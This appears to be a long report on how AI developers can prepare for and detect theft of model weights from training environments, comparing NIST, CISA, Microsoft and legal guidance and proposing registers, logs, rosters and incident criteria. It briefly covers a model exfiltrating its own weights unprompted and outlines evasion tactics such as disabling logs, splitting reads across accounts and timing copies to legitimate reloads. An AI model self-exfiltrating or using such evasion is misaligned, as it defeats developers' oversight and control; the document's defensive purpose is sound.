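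In January 2025 the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership that CISA runs with companies and other governments, published an *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. It is mainly a guide to voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents with CISA, so it would help a developer that wants to warn others but not one that is trying to stop a transfer of weights. Its definition of an incident is more useful. It applies the first half of Revision 3's definition to an AI system, other systems that it enables, and information stored on them (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*, a presentation to a NIST workshop).

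Raunak and Cihon list model theft as an example of such an incident. They have a separate category for harm from the misuse or malfunction of AI, which includes distillation by someone who wants an uncensored version of a model. NIST planned to work on the two categories separately.

The newest federal guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), has ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that compromise the operator's controls and that nobody, including the operator or an adversary, directed it to take. A model that copied its own weights out of the training environment unprompted could therefore meet the definition, but theft of the same weights by an intruder would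 not.

A developer can still borrow from it when planning for weight theft. The ten practices fall under five stages (prepare, detect, respond, recover and report) and refer throughout to the Cybersecurity Framework. NIST, NSA and CISA advise securing the monitoring systems, which applies to theft because an intruder who wants weights has a strong reason to switch off the logs first. They also advise verifying and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work. The same advice applies to a training run, which could start writing new checkpoints to storage that the intruder can still read if it restarts too early.

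One of two other projects NIST has under way is a Community Profile for AI, which applies the Cybersecurity Framework to the security of AI systems, attacks that use AI, and defence that uses AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) issued a preliminary draft for NIST in December 2025 and took comments until the end of January. NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026, and a NIST manager expected it "sometime this summer", according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). NIST's page for the project, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, still has the status "Reviewing Comments", so the summer release seems to have slipped.

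The other project is a set of control overlays, which adapt SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, to particular kinds of system. NIST plans five overlays, including one for AI developers, and lists model weights among the components they will address. NIST wants the developer overlay to connect the catalogue with existing advice on secure software development and on the misuse of powerful models. That overlay would be the most relevant of the five to weight theft, but NIST started with a different one. So far it has released a concept paper and, in January, an annotated outline for predictive AI (NIST, 2026), meaning systems that forecast or classify.

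Microsoft's more practical *Incident response readiness for AI systems* divides the response into three stages. In the first hour, responders block known bad inputs and restrict access. Over the first 24 hours, they extend those measures to variants of the problem. Over the following days or weeks, they fix the source. Each stage should have an owner, start and finish criteria, and escalation triggers, and should be followed by a period of monitoring.

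Microsoft adds several AI-specific categories of harm to the usual ones, including unsafe content, manipulation of a model and exposure of training data. Weight theft isn't one of them, and most of the reasons given for treating AI incidents differently don't apply to it. AI outputs are probabilistic, so a single test can't show that a fix works, and it may be impossible to trace bad behaviour to a single defect. Copying a file isn't probabilistic, so investigators with good logs can determine whether someone read the checkpoint.

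The part of Microsoft's advice that best fits a theft is that clear ownership and containment before investigation carry over "without modification". For a transfer in progress, containing first is better advice than CoSAI's, which puts forensic copies first. But Microsoft's timing needs changing. Its standard is that responders can carry out at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, and a thief with a 10 Gbit/s connection could copy a 2 TB model twice in that time.

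| Guidance | Does it name weight theft? | Trigger for a response | Steps | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | Yes, but with imitation as the example | General triage, with no threshold for weights | None for theft as such; the credential playbook covers one route | Sample matrix of roles |
| JCDC playbook | Its definition covers it | A broad definition of an AI incident | For sharing information | Doesn't assign it inside a company |
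| Microsoft | No | Tells organisations to set their own | Three stages, mostly for harmful outputs | An owner for each stage, whom the organisation chooses |
| NIST's AI profile | Covers the security of AI systems in general | Left to the organisation | Outcomes instead of steps | Left to the organisation |
| NIST's control overlays | Name weights as a component to protect | Developer overlay not yet out | Developer overlay not yet out | Developer overlay not yet out |

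None of these documents specifies which connection a responder should cut, which is perhaps unavoidable in guidance for many organisations. They also don't yet specify how much unexplained reading of a checkpoint should start a response, or which log to check first, though general guidance could include both.

### What laws and company policies require

Binding rules cover weights in more detail, though they mostly concern planning and reporting. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Under the law as enacted, the framework must describe how the developer secures *unreleased* weights, which would include checkpoints saved during training, against unauthorised modification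 or transfer. It must also describe how the developer identifies and responds to "critical safety incidents".

SB 53's definition of those incidents includes unauthorised access to weights, their modification and their exfiltration, but only where death or bodily injury results. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model and nobody is hurt, the developer may have nothing to report under this part of the definition, so a playbook that used the legal definition as its trigger would start far too late. Developers have 15 days from discovering a reportable incident to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

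The July 2025 version of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the exfiltration of model weights, including by the model itself, as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories have five days to send an initial report after becoming aware that a model was involved in such a breach. They then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

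New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred. The bill legislators passed earlier that year counted weight theft as a safety incident if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Hochul signed on the understanding that amendments would bring the law closer to California's, so developers should use the definition of a safety incident in the amended text.

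Ordinary breach laws may also apply. CoSAI notes that all 50 US states have them, that the EU has separate rules for personal data, finance and critical infrastructure, and that a company needs lawyers to work out which apply. Whether these laws cover stolen weights may depend on what the model memorised from its training data.

These deadlines generally run from when the developer discovers the incident or determines that one occurred. A playbook should therefore include a step for recording that time and the evidence for it, and name the person who sends each report. Without a record, the developer could lose the first day of a three-day reporting period to disagreement about when the period started.

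Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes reporting an incident, which a company does to an authority after the event, from responding to it, which happens in real time and involves everyone affected. The forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, warns against assuming that a duty to report can substitute for the ability to respond. That warning is sound, because a developer could meet every reporting deadline in California, New York and Brussels without preventing any weights from being stolen. The forum also warns against deadlines too short for thorough analysis, though its members have an obvious interest in longer ones.

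Companies' safety policies focus on preventing theft. METR compared the policies of 12 companies in December 2025 and found that 11 included measures to secure model weights. OpenAI's policy requires security controls during development for models that reach its "High" capability threshold. Anthropic and Google DeepMind likewise tie stronger protections to more dangerous capabilities. METR identified nine elements common to the policies, such as capability thresholds and accountability, but none covers responding to a theft.

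Anthropic's policy went further in one respect. Version 2.2, the one in METR's comparison, committed the company to develop procedures for a security incident involving model weights and to run exercises for it. This is the right commitment, but outsiders can't tell from it what the procedures contain. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, so METR's comparison is already out of date on that point.

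### Does weight theft fall outside existing practice?

CoSAI and Microsoft both extend established incident response. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful in *AI Security Priorities*. They accept that existing practice can deal with some AI incidents, such as leaks of personal data. But they argue that model theft, attacks on a model's integrity and misaligned behaviour fall "largely outside existing frameworks", and that there are no clear ways to detect, attribute or remedy such incidents.

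The paper also ranks the work that AI security needs, and playbooks come third for cost-effectiveness. The ranking deserves a closer look, because it is easy to read too much into it. Gekker and colleagues invited 30 experts to initial interviews and spoke to five, which helped them draw up a list of 60 possible projects. A workshop of 14 people from industry, government and civil society added to the list and scored each project for importance. Seven other experts scored the effort that each would take, and researchers counted the existing projects with the same aim. The formula was:

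cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing projects + 1))

One is added to the number of existing projects so that the value of solving a problem is divided among everyone working on it, including the newcomer. A neglected and fairly easy project can therefore score higher for cost-effectiveness than a much more important one. Incident response scored 1.00 for cost-effectiveness and 11.5 for importance, the second-lowest importance of the 20 projects for which the paper gives full results. Confidential computing, which protects weights in hardware while a model is running, scored 42.7 for importance but 0.02 for cost-effectiveness.

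The importance scores are also fragile. Participants rated projects from 1 to 5, and Gekker and colleagues converted those ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. With 14 people voting, a single rating of 5 adds about 7 points to a project's average, more than half of incident response's average score. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings and that the groups were small.

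Incident response ranks third on the published cost-effectiveness list only because the list leaves out projects that were also among the ten most important. One of these, a project on auditing AI companies, had a higher raw score, which put incident response fourth. The ranking still suggests that playbooks are good value for the effort, which fits the gap in the guidance, and the experts disagreed less about the importance of playbooks than about that of the average project. But the ranking doesn't show that the experts considered playbooks the third most important need.

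The workshop also did not vote on whether existing frameworks cover model theft. Participants chose and ranked the topics, and individual experts then wrote the analysis of each one from their own knowledge. The claim is therefore an expert judgement, not the result of comparing frameworks. Several of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and the paper discloses that some of its recommendations could expand the market for those services. The disclosure gives testing, auditing, standards and public-private partnerships as examples, so the conflict of interest seems weaker for playbooks.

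The claim looks too strong on detection. Copying weights means reading a file and moving data, and security teams have long monitored both. A slow transfer may be hard to spot in a busy training environment, but the method isn't new. Attribution is difficult in most espionage cases, whether the target is a model or the plans for an aircraft. The claim is strongest on remedies. Gekker and colleagues list possible responses for an AI provider after an incident, such as isolating servers, revoking access, retraining a model or returning to an earlier checkpoint. All of these act on systems that the provider still controls. CoSAI's advice to recover by going back to a trusted version has the same limit.

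The two sides disagree less than the phrase "outside existing frameworks" suggests. Gekker and colleagues also say that the field should adapt proven methods to AI instead of starting again. They propose separate playbooks for developers, deployers and regulators, with clear authority to make disruptive decisions, and exercises that simulate model theft to test the playbooks. A security team following CoSAI's or Microsoft's guidance could agree to all of this.

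At NIST's workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon asked whether existing guidance was sufficient and whether AI incidents were different from other incidents. Nelson (2026), the first author of Revision 3, asked in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* which example incidents would justify new guidance. An attacker who uses AI to write better phishing emails may not require new steps from the defender. Weight theft is a stronger case for new guidance because the thief can still have the model after all the usual response steps have succeeded.

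NIST published a report in the autumn on a workshop about incident management. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin dated 2 November, lists an update to SP 800-61, NIST's incident response guide, as one of the main areas for future work. NIST will also explore new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents, but the bulletin gives no date for either.

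## What must be in place before an incident in a training environment?

Most of the preparation for weight theft is ordinary security work. An AI developer needs a response policy, trained staff and well-protected accounts, as any company does, and Kral's advice to prepare a response team through planning, communication and practice applies unchanged. The rest differs because a training environment routinely creates and moves new copies of the developer's most valuable file.

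Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, a draft for NIST, marked the parts of the Cybersecurity Framework where standard practice is enough for securing AI systems. These include inventories of hardware and the involvement of suppliers in incident planning. They wanted something new for network traffic, the classification of assets and inventories of data. That is a sensible division, although their advice on data inventories concerns training datasets and doesn't deal with weights. For weights, the division looks roughly like this:

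| Preparation | Outcome in Revision 3 | Is ordinary practice enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident response policy | GV.PO | Yes, if it covers interrupting a training run |
| Training for each role | PR.AT-02 | Yes, if it includes the engineers who run the cluster |
| Inventories of hardware and software | ID.AM-01, ID.AM-02 | Yes |
| Accounts and access | PR.AA | Yes, but far fewer people should be able to read the weights |
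| Encryption | PR.DS-01, PR.DS-02, PR.DS-10 | Yes in storage and transit; weights in use need special hardware |
| Inventory of data | ID.AM-07 | No, it needs an entry for every copy |
| Priority of assets | ID.AM-05 | No, it must reflect what each model can do |
| Map of network traffic | ID.AM-03 | No, because normal traffic can look like theft |
| Log records | PR.PS-04 | No, they must cover reads, jobs and keys |
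| Supplier terms | GV.SC-05, GV.SC-08 | Mostly, but with response times in minutes |
| Communication and rosters | RS.CO, GV.RR-02 | No, they must work with an intruder or a suspect inside |

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends restricting access to weights by role, keeping them on secure servers instead of local devices, and encrypting them in storage and in transit. RAND lists these controls under model deployment, but a developer needs them from the first checkpoint.

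### A register of every copy

Nelson and colleagues recommend that data inventories include classifications, owners, and logical and physical locations, so that responders can work out what an incident may have involved (ID.AM-07). For weights, this inventory has to become a register with an entry for every stored copy. The security chapter of the EU's voluntary code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), already commits signatories to a secure registry of the devices and locations that hold unreleased weights. It doesn't specify what else an entry should contain. An entry for an invented training run might look like this:

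| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Run 17, step 480,000, saved 3 November at 02:10 UTC |
| Model | Next main model, before safety training |
| Capability tier | Highest (assumed until tested) |
| Size | 2 TB of weights, 8 TB of other training state |
| Location | Storage cluster B, first data centre |
| Hash | One for each part of the file, in a separate signed list |
| Encryption state | Encrypted in storage, readable in accelerator memory |
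| Key holder | Key management team; the cloud provider has no access |
| Accounts able to read it | Training job, evaluation job, two storage administrators |
| Status | Live; due for deletion on 17 November |

A backup in another data centre would have its own entry, since a thief could take either copy. Responders can compare a copy's size with the amount of data that left the network.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. If a checkpoint's hash still matches the one recorded when it was saved, nobody has altered the file since, though somebody could have sabotaged the training run before then. A hash can also identify a stolen file that turns up elsewhere, but only if the thief left it unchanged, because compressing the weights or converting them to another format changes the hash. The hashes should be kept where storage administrators can't edit them. Otherwise an intruder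 who alters a checkpoint could replace its hash too.

Knowing whether a checkpoint is encrypted and who holds its key helps responders judge whether a thief could use a copied file. Each checkpoint should have its own key, because a record of a shared key's use won't show which checkpoint somebody opened. The *Code of Practice* calls for at least 256-bit security, with keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that stores them apart from a computer's ordinary files. Different people should control the keys and the storage, so that no single account can take both a checkpoint and its key.

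The list of accounts has to include anyone who can grant themselves access, such as an administrator of the login system, as well as the software accounts that run jobs. The *Code of Practice* has signatories check access to unreleased weights at least every six months. That is reasonable for routine reviews but too infrequent for an investigation, because somebody could gain and lose access between two checks without appearing in either. The register should draw the list from the access system automatically and keep its history, so that responders can see who could read a checkpoint on a particular night.

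The capability tier applies NIST's recommendation (ID.AM-05) that organisations rank their assets to decide where to focus protection and response (Nelson et al.). Companies usually rank data by its secrecy or its value to the business, but the ranking of weights should also depend on what a thief could do with the model. Megas and colleagues agree that AI systems need new classifications but don't propose any.

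Most checkpoints have no test results when the training software saves them, so a developer should give each one the tier it expects the finished model to reach, then lower it if tests justify that. Leaving the tier blank or starting at the bottom would be risky. RAND similarly suggested that developers could protect potentially risky models by default until somebody has assessed them. Tiers can also fall over time. Under the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), the security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

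The software that writes each checkpoint should also add its entry to the register, because a run that saves a checkpoint every hour for 90 days produces 2,160 of them, too many to record by hand. Nelson and colleagues recommend automatic updates for inventories of hardware, software and supplier services, but don't mention them in their recommendation on data. Automatic updates matter at least as much for weights as they do for those inventories.

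Developers delete most checkpoints to save space, but they should keep the entries, because a thief may have copied a checkpoint before its deletion. Automation also misses copies that people make outside the training software, for instance when a researcher moves a model to another machine to debug it. Alerts on copying to unmanaged devices, which the *Code of Practice* also includes, would catch some of these copies. Regular scans for very large files that have no entry would find others.

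The finished register shows what is worth stealing and where it is, so few people should be able to read it. Responders need a recent copy they can open when the company's normal systems are down or under an intruder's control.

### Records that must exist beforehand

Responders can't recreate a log that nobody kept. CoSAI's baseline for AI systems includes logins and the use of computing resources, but a suspected theft from a training environment calls for four more specific records:

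| Record | What it should contain | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reads of checkpoint storage | Account, machine, file and the portion read | How much of the weights did someone read? |
| Outbound traffic | Source, destination and volume | Did a similar amount of data leave, and where did it go? |
| Job scheduler | Who submitted each job, what code it ran and on which machines | Was there a legitimate reason for the read? |
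| Key use | Each request to unlock a checkpoint, and the machine that made it | Could the reader decrypt the file? |

These records are much more useful when compared with each other. Suppose an account reads an entire checkpoint at 3 a.m. If the scheduler shows an evaluation job starting on the same machine a minute earlier, the read is probably legitimate. If there is no job but there is a key request and 2 TB of outbound traffic, someone has probably stolen the model. This comparison only works if the clocks on all four systems are synchronised.

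The storage log should also let responders add up reads across accounts. Training software usually splits a large checkpoint into many parts, so a thief with several stolen accounts could copy a few parts with each and get the whole model without any single account reading all of it.

The machines that hold weights also need a record of every device that someone attaches, in case the thief uses a portable drive.

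An intruder with administrator rights can delete logs from the machine that produced them. Nelson and colleagues recommend constantly transferring log data to a few log servers. For weights, those servers should have different administrators from the training environment, and nobody should be able to delete records early. The developer also has to decide how long to keep the records. CoSAI advises setting retention goals when designing a system but gives no period. If the developer keeps logs for only two weeks and a thief spreads a transfer over 30 days, the earliest records of the theft would be deleted before the transfer finished.

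A better rule would be to keep read and key records for as long as the model is worth stealing. These records need not take much storage. Ten million read records a day, at 500 bytes each, come to 5 GB, or about 1.8 TB a year, which is less than the weights of one trillion-parameter model and far less than a full recording of network traffic.

### Why normal traffic makes baselines hard to set

Security teams often look for theft by measuring normal activity and investigating departures from it. In a training environment, normal activity includes reading whole models at odd hours. When an accelerator fails, at any hour, the training software loads the latest checkpoint and resumes. Evaluation jobs also load new checkpoints to test them. If 50 evaluation jobs a day each read 2 TB of weights, a thief who copies the model once adds only 2% to that day's total of 100 TB. Spread over 30 days,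 the same theft would add less than 0.1% to each day's total.

The baseline also goes out of date quickly. A new run may use twice as many accelerators or train a model several times the size, so its first week will look abnormal compared with the last run.

Outbound traffic is easier to monitor, because most of a training cluster's traffic stays inside the cluster. But developers send finished models to inference servers in other regions, and some split training between data centres. A legitimate 2 TB transfer to a new site looks the same as a theft if the monitor measures only volume.

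For mapping network traffic (ID.AM-03), Megas and colleagues suggest sorting it into four groups: internal traffic from people, internal traffic from automated processes, internal traffic from AI tools, and external traffic. This could help in an office, but almost all the large transfers in a training cluster would fall into the automated group. A developer would have to divide that group further, perhaps into training, evaluation, backup and delivery to inference servers. Megas and colleagues also see value in tracking traffic around model registries (stores of finished models), mainly to detect attempts to insert something malicious. The same records would also show when a model is copied out of the registry.

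It is probably better for a developer to rely less on statistics and require every full read of a checkpoint to match a scheduled job, and every large outbound transfer to match an approved destination in the register. An unmatched transfer deserves attention even if its size is normal, although the developer still has to decide how much evidence justifies declaring an incident. This method won't catch everything. An employee could submit a real evaluation job that also copies the weights, and then only the outbound record would look wrong.

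Limiting outbound bandwidth avoids the need for a baseline. RAND includes physical limits on bandwidth between weights and the outside world among its more advanced measures. At 10 megabits per second, a 2 TB model would take about 18.5 days to transfer out, and a version compressed to 0.5 TB would take between four and five days. The developer would need a separate, closely supervised route for legitimate transfers, which is inconvenient, but responders would have days to act and wouldn't depend on someone noticing an alert within minutes.

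### Contracts with cloud and data centre operators

If a developer rents its machines, it may not be able to isolate them or see all of their logs. Nelson and colleagues recommend that the contract clearly define each party's responsibilities, including the provider's authority to act on the customer's behalf and any limits on it. Their example is a provider immediately deactivating services to contain an incident. They don't suggest response times, so a developer has to set them based on how quickly an attacker could copy out its weights.

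The developer should be able to cut outbound connections and suspend accounts without the provider's help, and use the provider as a backup. An attacker can copy out a compressed model over a 10 Gbit/s connection in about seven minutes, so a provider that promises to answer within an hour is too slow. Even a five-minute promise leaves little time once someone at the developer has read the alert and called the provider. For the backup role, the contract could require a named engineer to answer an emergency call within five minutes at any hour, and to isolate a host within another five.

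The contract should also state what the provider may do without the developer's approval. In an emergency, the provider should be allowed to block an outbound connection, since this is easy to reverse and may leave the training run working. Shutting down or wiping a host should require approval from whichever role at the developer holds that authority, because it destroys any evidence in memory.

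The provider probably holds logs that the developer can't see, such as logs of its own staff's access to the underlying machines. If the developer owns the machines but rents space in a data centre, the data centre's operator may hold the door records and camera footage, which matter if someone carried out a drive. The contract should list each type of record, how long the supplier keeps it and how quickly the supplier must hand it over. An hour might be reasonable for network records and a day for footage, provided the supplier stops automatic deletion at once. The developer should continuously receive copies of any records it would need while weights are being transferred out.

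Nelson and colleagues observe that a provider can be the first to notice an attack because it sees activity across many customers. They recommend requiring suppliers to disclose incidents (GV.SC-05). But they warn that providers often have privileged access to customers' systems and may have malicious insiders or suffer breaches of their own. The developer therefore needs a second contact in the provider's security or legal department, separate from the staff who run its machines. The same terms should apply to contractors who can reach the weights. The April 2026 case in which outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview began in a contractor's environment.

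Revision 3 gives a Low priority to what happens after a supplier relationship ends (GV.SC-10). That is too low for model weights, since copies may remain on the provider's disks and in its backups. Under the AI Office's code, security measures continue until a model's weights are public or securely deleted. A contract should require the provider to prove deletion and to give access to old logs for some time afterwards, in case a theft is discovered late.

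Large cloud companies may refuse to negotiate such terms with a small customer. The developer should then at least hold its own encryption keys, control its own outbound connections and copy its logs elsewhere, because none of these measures depends on how quickly the provider responds.

### Communication that an intruder cannot read

NIST's 2012 guide recommended several different means of communication in case one fails. In a weight theft, the usual channels may keep working while the thief reads them. An intruder who controls the company's login system may be able to open its email, chat, calendars and shared documents, and learn when to hurry or which route out responders are about to close.

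Responders should start with the encrypted chat in the SANS checklist, which is set up away from the usual servers. It protects them only if its accounts don't depend on the company login and nobody opens it on a device that company administrators can control. Members should verify one another in person when they join, because an intruder could otherwise pose as a colleague who has lost a phone. They should turn off disappearing messages, since lawyers and investigators will need a record of who decided what. They should also keep a printed copy of the playbook and telephone list in case nobody can log in to anything.

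Automatic tools can reveal the response before anyone mentions it. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider creating tickets automatically for certain alerts (DE.AE-06), but in many companies hundreds of people can read the tickets. An alert about weights should go to a restricted queue or straight to the separate channel.

AI agents need the same scrutiny as people. The *Code of Practice* counts AI models among possible insider threats, and an agent that summarises company chat or helps analyse logs may be running on the model under investigation. Responders should keep such agents out of the incident channel until they have ruled out the model's involvement.

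Outsiders also need a way to report a suspected theft, because a researcher who finds the model on a public site may be the first to notice it. The *Code of Practice* includes secure channels for third parties to report security problems. Someone on the response roster should monitor the reporting channel day and night.

### A roster that works when a colleague is a suspect

If the account that read the checkpoint belongs to the storage administrator on call, an ordinary roster would send them the alert. The administrator may well be innocent, since thieves often use stolen accounts, but shouldn't be the one to investigate.

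Insiders are a realistic concern. Thiergart cites a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip designs. He estimated in May 2025 that most leading developers were only just approaching the level of security that can withstand insider threats. The examples in the *Code of Practice* include senior managers and senior researchers, so whoever draws up the roster can't assume that the suspect will be junior.

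Every role on the roster, including the incident commander, needs at least two deputies, one of whom reports to a different manager. Before calling anyone else, the first responder should compare the roster with the register's list of accounts that can read the checkpoint. Anyone whose account is involved stays out of the investigation until somebody else has cleared them. The rule should apply automatically and to everyone, so that leaving a person out is not an accusation. If the developer also varies who gets called for routine alerts, a suspect who isn't called will have less reason to be alarmed.

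The people who understand the storage system are often the ones who can read the weights, which makes them possible suspects. CoSAI's suggested response team includes AI engineers, data scientists, security analysts and lawyers, but doesn't specify anyone who runs the cluster. A developer should train at least one engineer who knows the storage and scheduler well and has no standing access to the weights. This is easier if few people have access, as RAND recommends. However, Thiergart warns that the extreme compartmentalisation common in government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, so a developer will probably have to accept more possible suspects than a security team would like.

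The investigators also need powers that don't depend on the suspects. At least two people outside the administrators' team should be able to suspend any account, including an administrator's, and to read the logs without being able to change them. They can use emergency accounts that alert several people at every login. If suspicion falls on the security team, the developer needs an outside response firm it has already hired and vetted. The *Code of Practice* calls for background checks on people who may obtain access to unreleased weights or to the systems that manage that access, which would cover these responders too.

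Nelson and colleagues note that the incident lead is often responsible for safeguarding the response records, which may name staff who behaved improperly. If the lead comes under suspicion, a deputy must be able to take over the records and lock the lead out at once. Nelson and colleagues also recommend notifying human resources when malicious insider activity has occurred. When the incident involves model weights, the developer should bring in one named person from human resources and one lawyer earlier, while an employee is only suspected. Suspending an innocent employee could be unlawful, and alerting the person responsible could give them time to finish copying the weights.

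## When should a suspected weight compromise be declared an incident?

A developer should declare an incident as soon as somebody has read model weights and nobody can quickly explain why. If it waits for proof that a copy has left, the theft will usually be over. But a training environment reads weights constantly, and most odd-looking reads are innocent, so the developer has to decide beforehand how much suspicion justifies each action.

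### From an alert to an incident

In the SANS cycle, responders make this decision during identification. Kral says this step involves gathering events from sources such as logs, error messages and firewalls, deciding whether a departure from normal is an incident, and determining its scope. Kral recommends at least two handlers, one to assess the incident and one to gather evidence. This division suits a suspected theft because the person tracing a transfer shouldn't also have to save the logs before someone deletes them.

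Revision 3 divides the same work between two Functions. Under Detect, an organisation monitors its networks, buildings, staff, suppliers and computers, and analyses events that look harmful. Nelson and colleagues expect far more of these events than people could read, so they recommend filtering them with software first. The organisation declares an incident when events meet criteria it has already defined (DE.AE-08). Under Respond, somebody checks the report, estimates how severe and urgent the incident is, and ranks it against other incidents (RS.MA).

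Nelson and colleagues add that a team should apply the criteria to the "known and assumed characteristics" of the activity. Because assumptions count, responders can declare an incident before they are certain. If an account read a whole checkpoint and the traffic records for that hour are missing, the team can assume, until it learns otherwise, that the data was exfiltrated.

They also recommend considering known false positives. In a training environment, these include the full reads that follow a hardware failure. An intruder who has watched the cluster for a few weeks will know about these reads and could copy the weights just after an accelerator fails. Any exemption should therefore name a particular job, its machines and its destination, and expire when the job ends.

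NIST's draft *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (Megas et al., 2025) treats standard practice as sufficient for declaring incidents involving AI systems, and calls for new criteria only at the next step, triage. The standard rule, DE.AE-08 in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, is to declare an incident when adverse events meet defined criteria. This rule applies to weights unchanged, but responders can't apply it until someone writes the criteria, and neither document supplies any for weights.

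### Criteria for weights

A developer could declare an incident whenever one of these is true:

- An account has read more than a tenth of a checkpoint, and nobody has matched the read to an approved job within ten minutes.
- A large amount of data has gone from the training environment to a destination that nobody approved.
- Someone without permission holds working credentials for checkpoint storage or its encryption keys.
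- The hash of a stored checkpoint has changed.
- The logging of reads or outbound traffic has stopped, and no planned maintenance explains it.
- An outsider credibly reports having seen the weights.

The figures of one tenth and ten minutes are only examples. At 10 Gbit/s, an attacker would have copied 0.75 TB of a 2 TB model after ten minutes, so responders could still stop the transfer before it finished. A version compressed to 0.5 TB would already have been copied in full, which is a reason to let software take the first steps while people are still investigating.

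None of these criteria requires anyone to have suffered harm, although some definitions of an AI incident do. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme for reporting AI security incidents, which has become the basis for a European (ETSI) standard. Under this scheme, an event is an incident only if it leads to harm, such as injury, damage to property or a breach of intellectual property law. A completed theft of weights might qualify as an intellectual property breach, but a theft that responders stopped halfway might not. Requiring harm is a reasonable way to decide what goes into a database, but it is no better as a trigger for a response than California's legal definition, which also requires harm.

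Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, argue that the exfiltration of weights should trigger escalation whether or not anyone has confirmed harm. Their model is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox, however few there are. They justify escalating before harm when three conditions hold together:

- There is little time to intervene.
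- Severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts.
- Nobody can see both the cause and the resulting harm.

Weight theft clearly meets the conditions on time and visibility, since a transfer can take minutes and the developer can't see what a thief does with the model. It is less clear that it meets the condition on likelihood, because a single alert rarely makes severe harm likely. But a team that waited until severe harm was likely would hardly ever act in time.

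The proposal also lacks a direct test. Gomez and colleagues applied their framework to ten incidents, none of them a theft of weights, and found that it would escalate five. Their framework is also meant for deciding when an incident needs international coordination, and a company should start its own response well before that.

Company lawyers may resist declaring early because they fear it will start a legal reporting deadline. To address this, a playbook can have the team record both when it declared a *suspected* compromise and started work, and when the company concluded that it had something to report. The lawyers should agree to the wording in advance, since calling an incident "suspected" won't postpone a deadline that runs from discovery.

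### Why common severity scales rate a silent copy too low

Once a team has declared an incident, it has to decide how serious the incident is. Nelson and colleagues list six factors that an organisation might use. For a suspected theft of weights, most of them say little:

| Factor in Revision 3 | In a suspected theft of weights |
|---|---|
| Asset criticality | Depends on what the model can do |
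| Functional impact | Almost always none |
| Data impact | Loss of secrecy, perhaps with no personal data |
| Stage of observed activity | Anything from a stolen password to a finished transfer |
| Threat actor characterisation | Usually unknown in the first hours |
| Recoverability | None, once a copy is out |

Only asset criticality and the stage of activity help much in distinguishing one suspected theft from another. If a team counts all six factors equally, the lack of functional impact will lower the rating every time.

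The US government's scoring system for cyber incidents can underrate a weight theft because it averages scores across categories. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* include functional impact, information impact and recoverability among the inputs. *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region* describes the score as a weighted average of eight categories, from 0 to 100. In the first hour of a theft, responders might know only that secret data has been taken and cannot be recovered. If the eight weights were equal, full marks for information impact and recoverability and zero for the other six would give a score of 25, lower than an outage that scored 40 in every category. The actual weights would change these figures, but in any average, low scores in some categories can offset the highest possible score in another.

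Other scales are based on the number of people affected. Gomez and colleagues commend the EU's thresholds for financial firms under its Digital Operational Resilience Act because they are measurable. They cover incidents that affect more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, last over 24 hours, reach two or more member states, or cost more than €100,000. These thresholds make sense for a bank whose payments stop working, but when someone silently copies a model, no service stops and no user notices. Only the financial threshold could apply, and the developer would first have to estimate the theft's cost.

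Scales based on personal data have a similar gap. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Incident Response Playbook Template* has responders ask what personal information was involved, and for stolen weights the answer may be none. In its AI draft, NIST suggests that a model is generally as sensitive as the data it was trained on and the data it can access in use. This is a fair guide to the risk of leaking private data, but it would rate a model trained on public web pages as barely sensitive, even if the model could break into a power company.

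Microsoft warns against judging severity only by the number of records. It suggests also considering where the model is deployed, which people are affected and what kind of content is involved, but an unreleased checkpoint would score low on all three. Kral's example is more useful here because it rates data stolen from human resources above a failed server, and by analogy stolen weights would rate high. But Kral bases priority on the impact on the organisation, and a theft that is only suspected has had no visible impact.

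### A scale based on the model and the evidence

A more useful scale would combine the capability tier of the model with the strength of the evidence. The version here is an illustration, and no standard or company has adopted it. It has four levels of evidence:

- **Access possible.** Somebody without permission could have read the weights, for example because a storage password leaked, but no log shows a read.
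- **Access confirmed.** The logs show a read that no approved job explains.
- **Transfer likely.** A similar amount of data also left the network, or a portable drive is missing from a machine that holds weights.
- **Copy confirmed outside.** Somebody has found the weights elsewhere, and the developer has matched them to its own.

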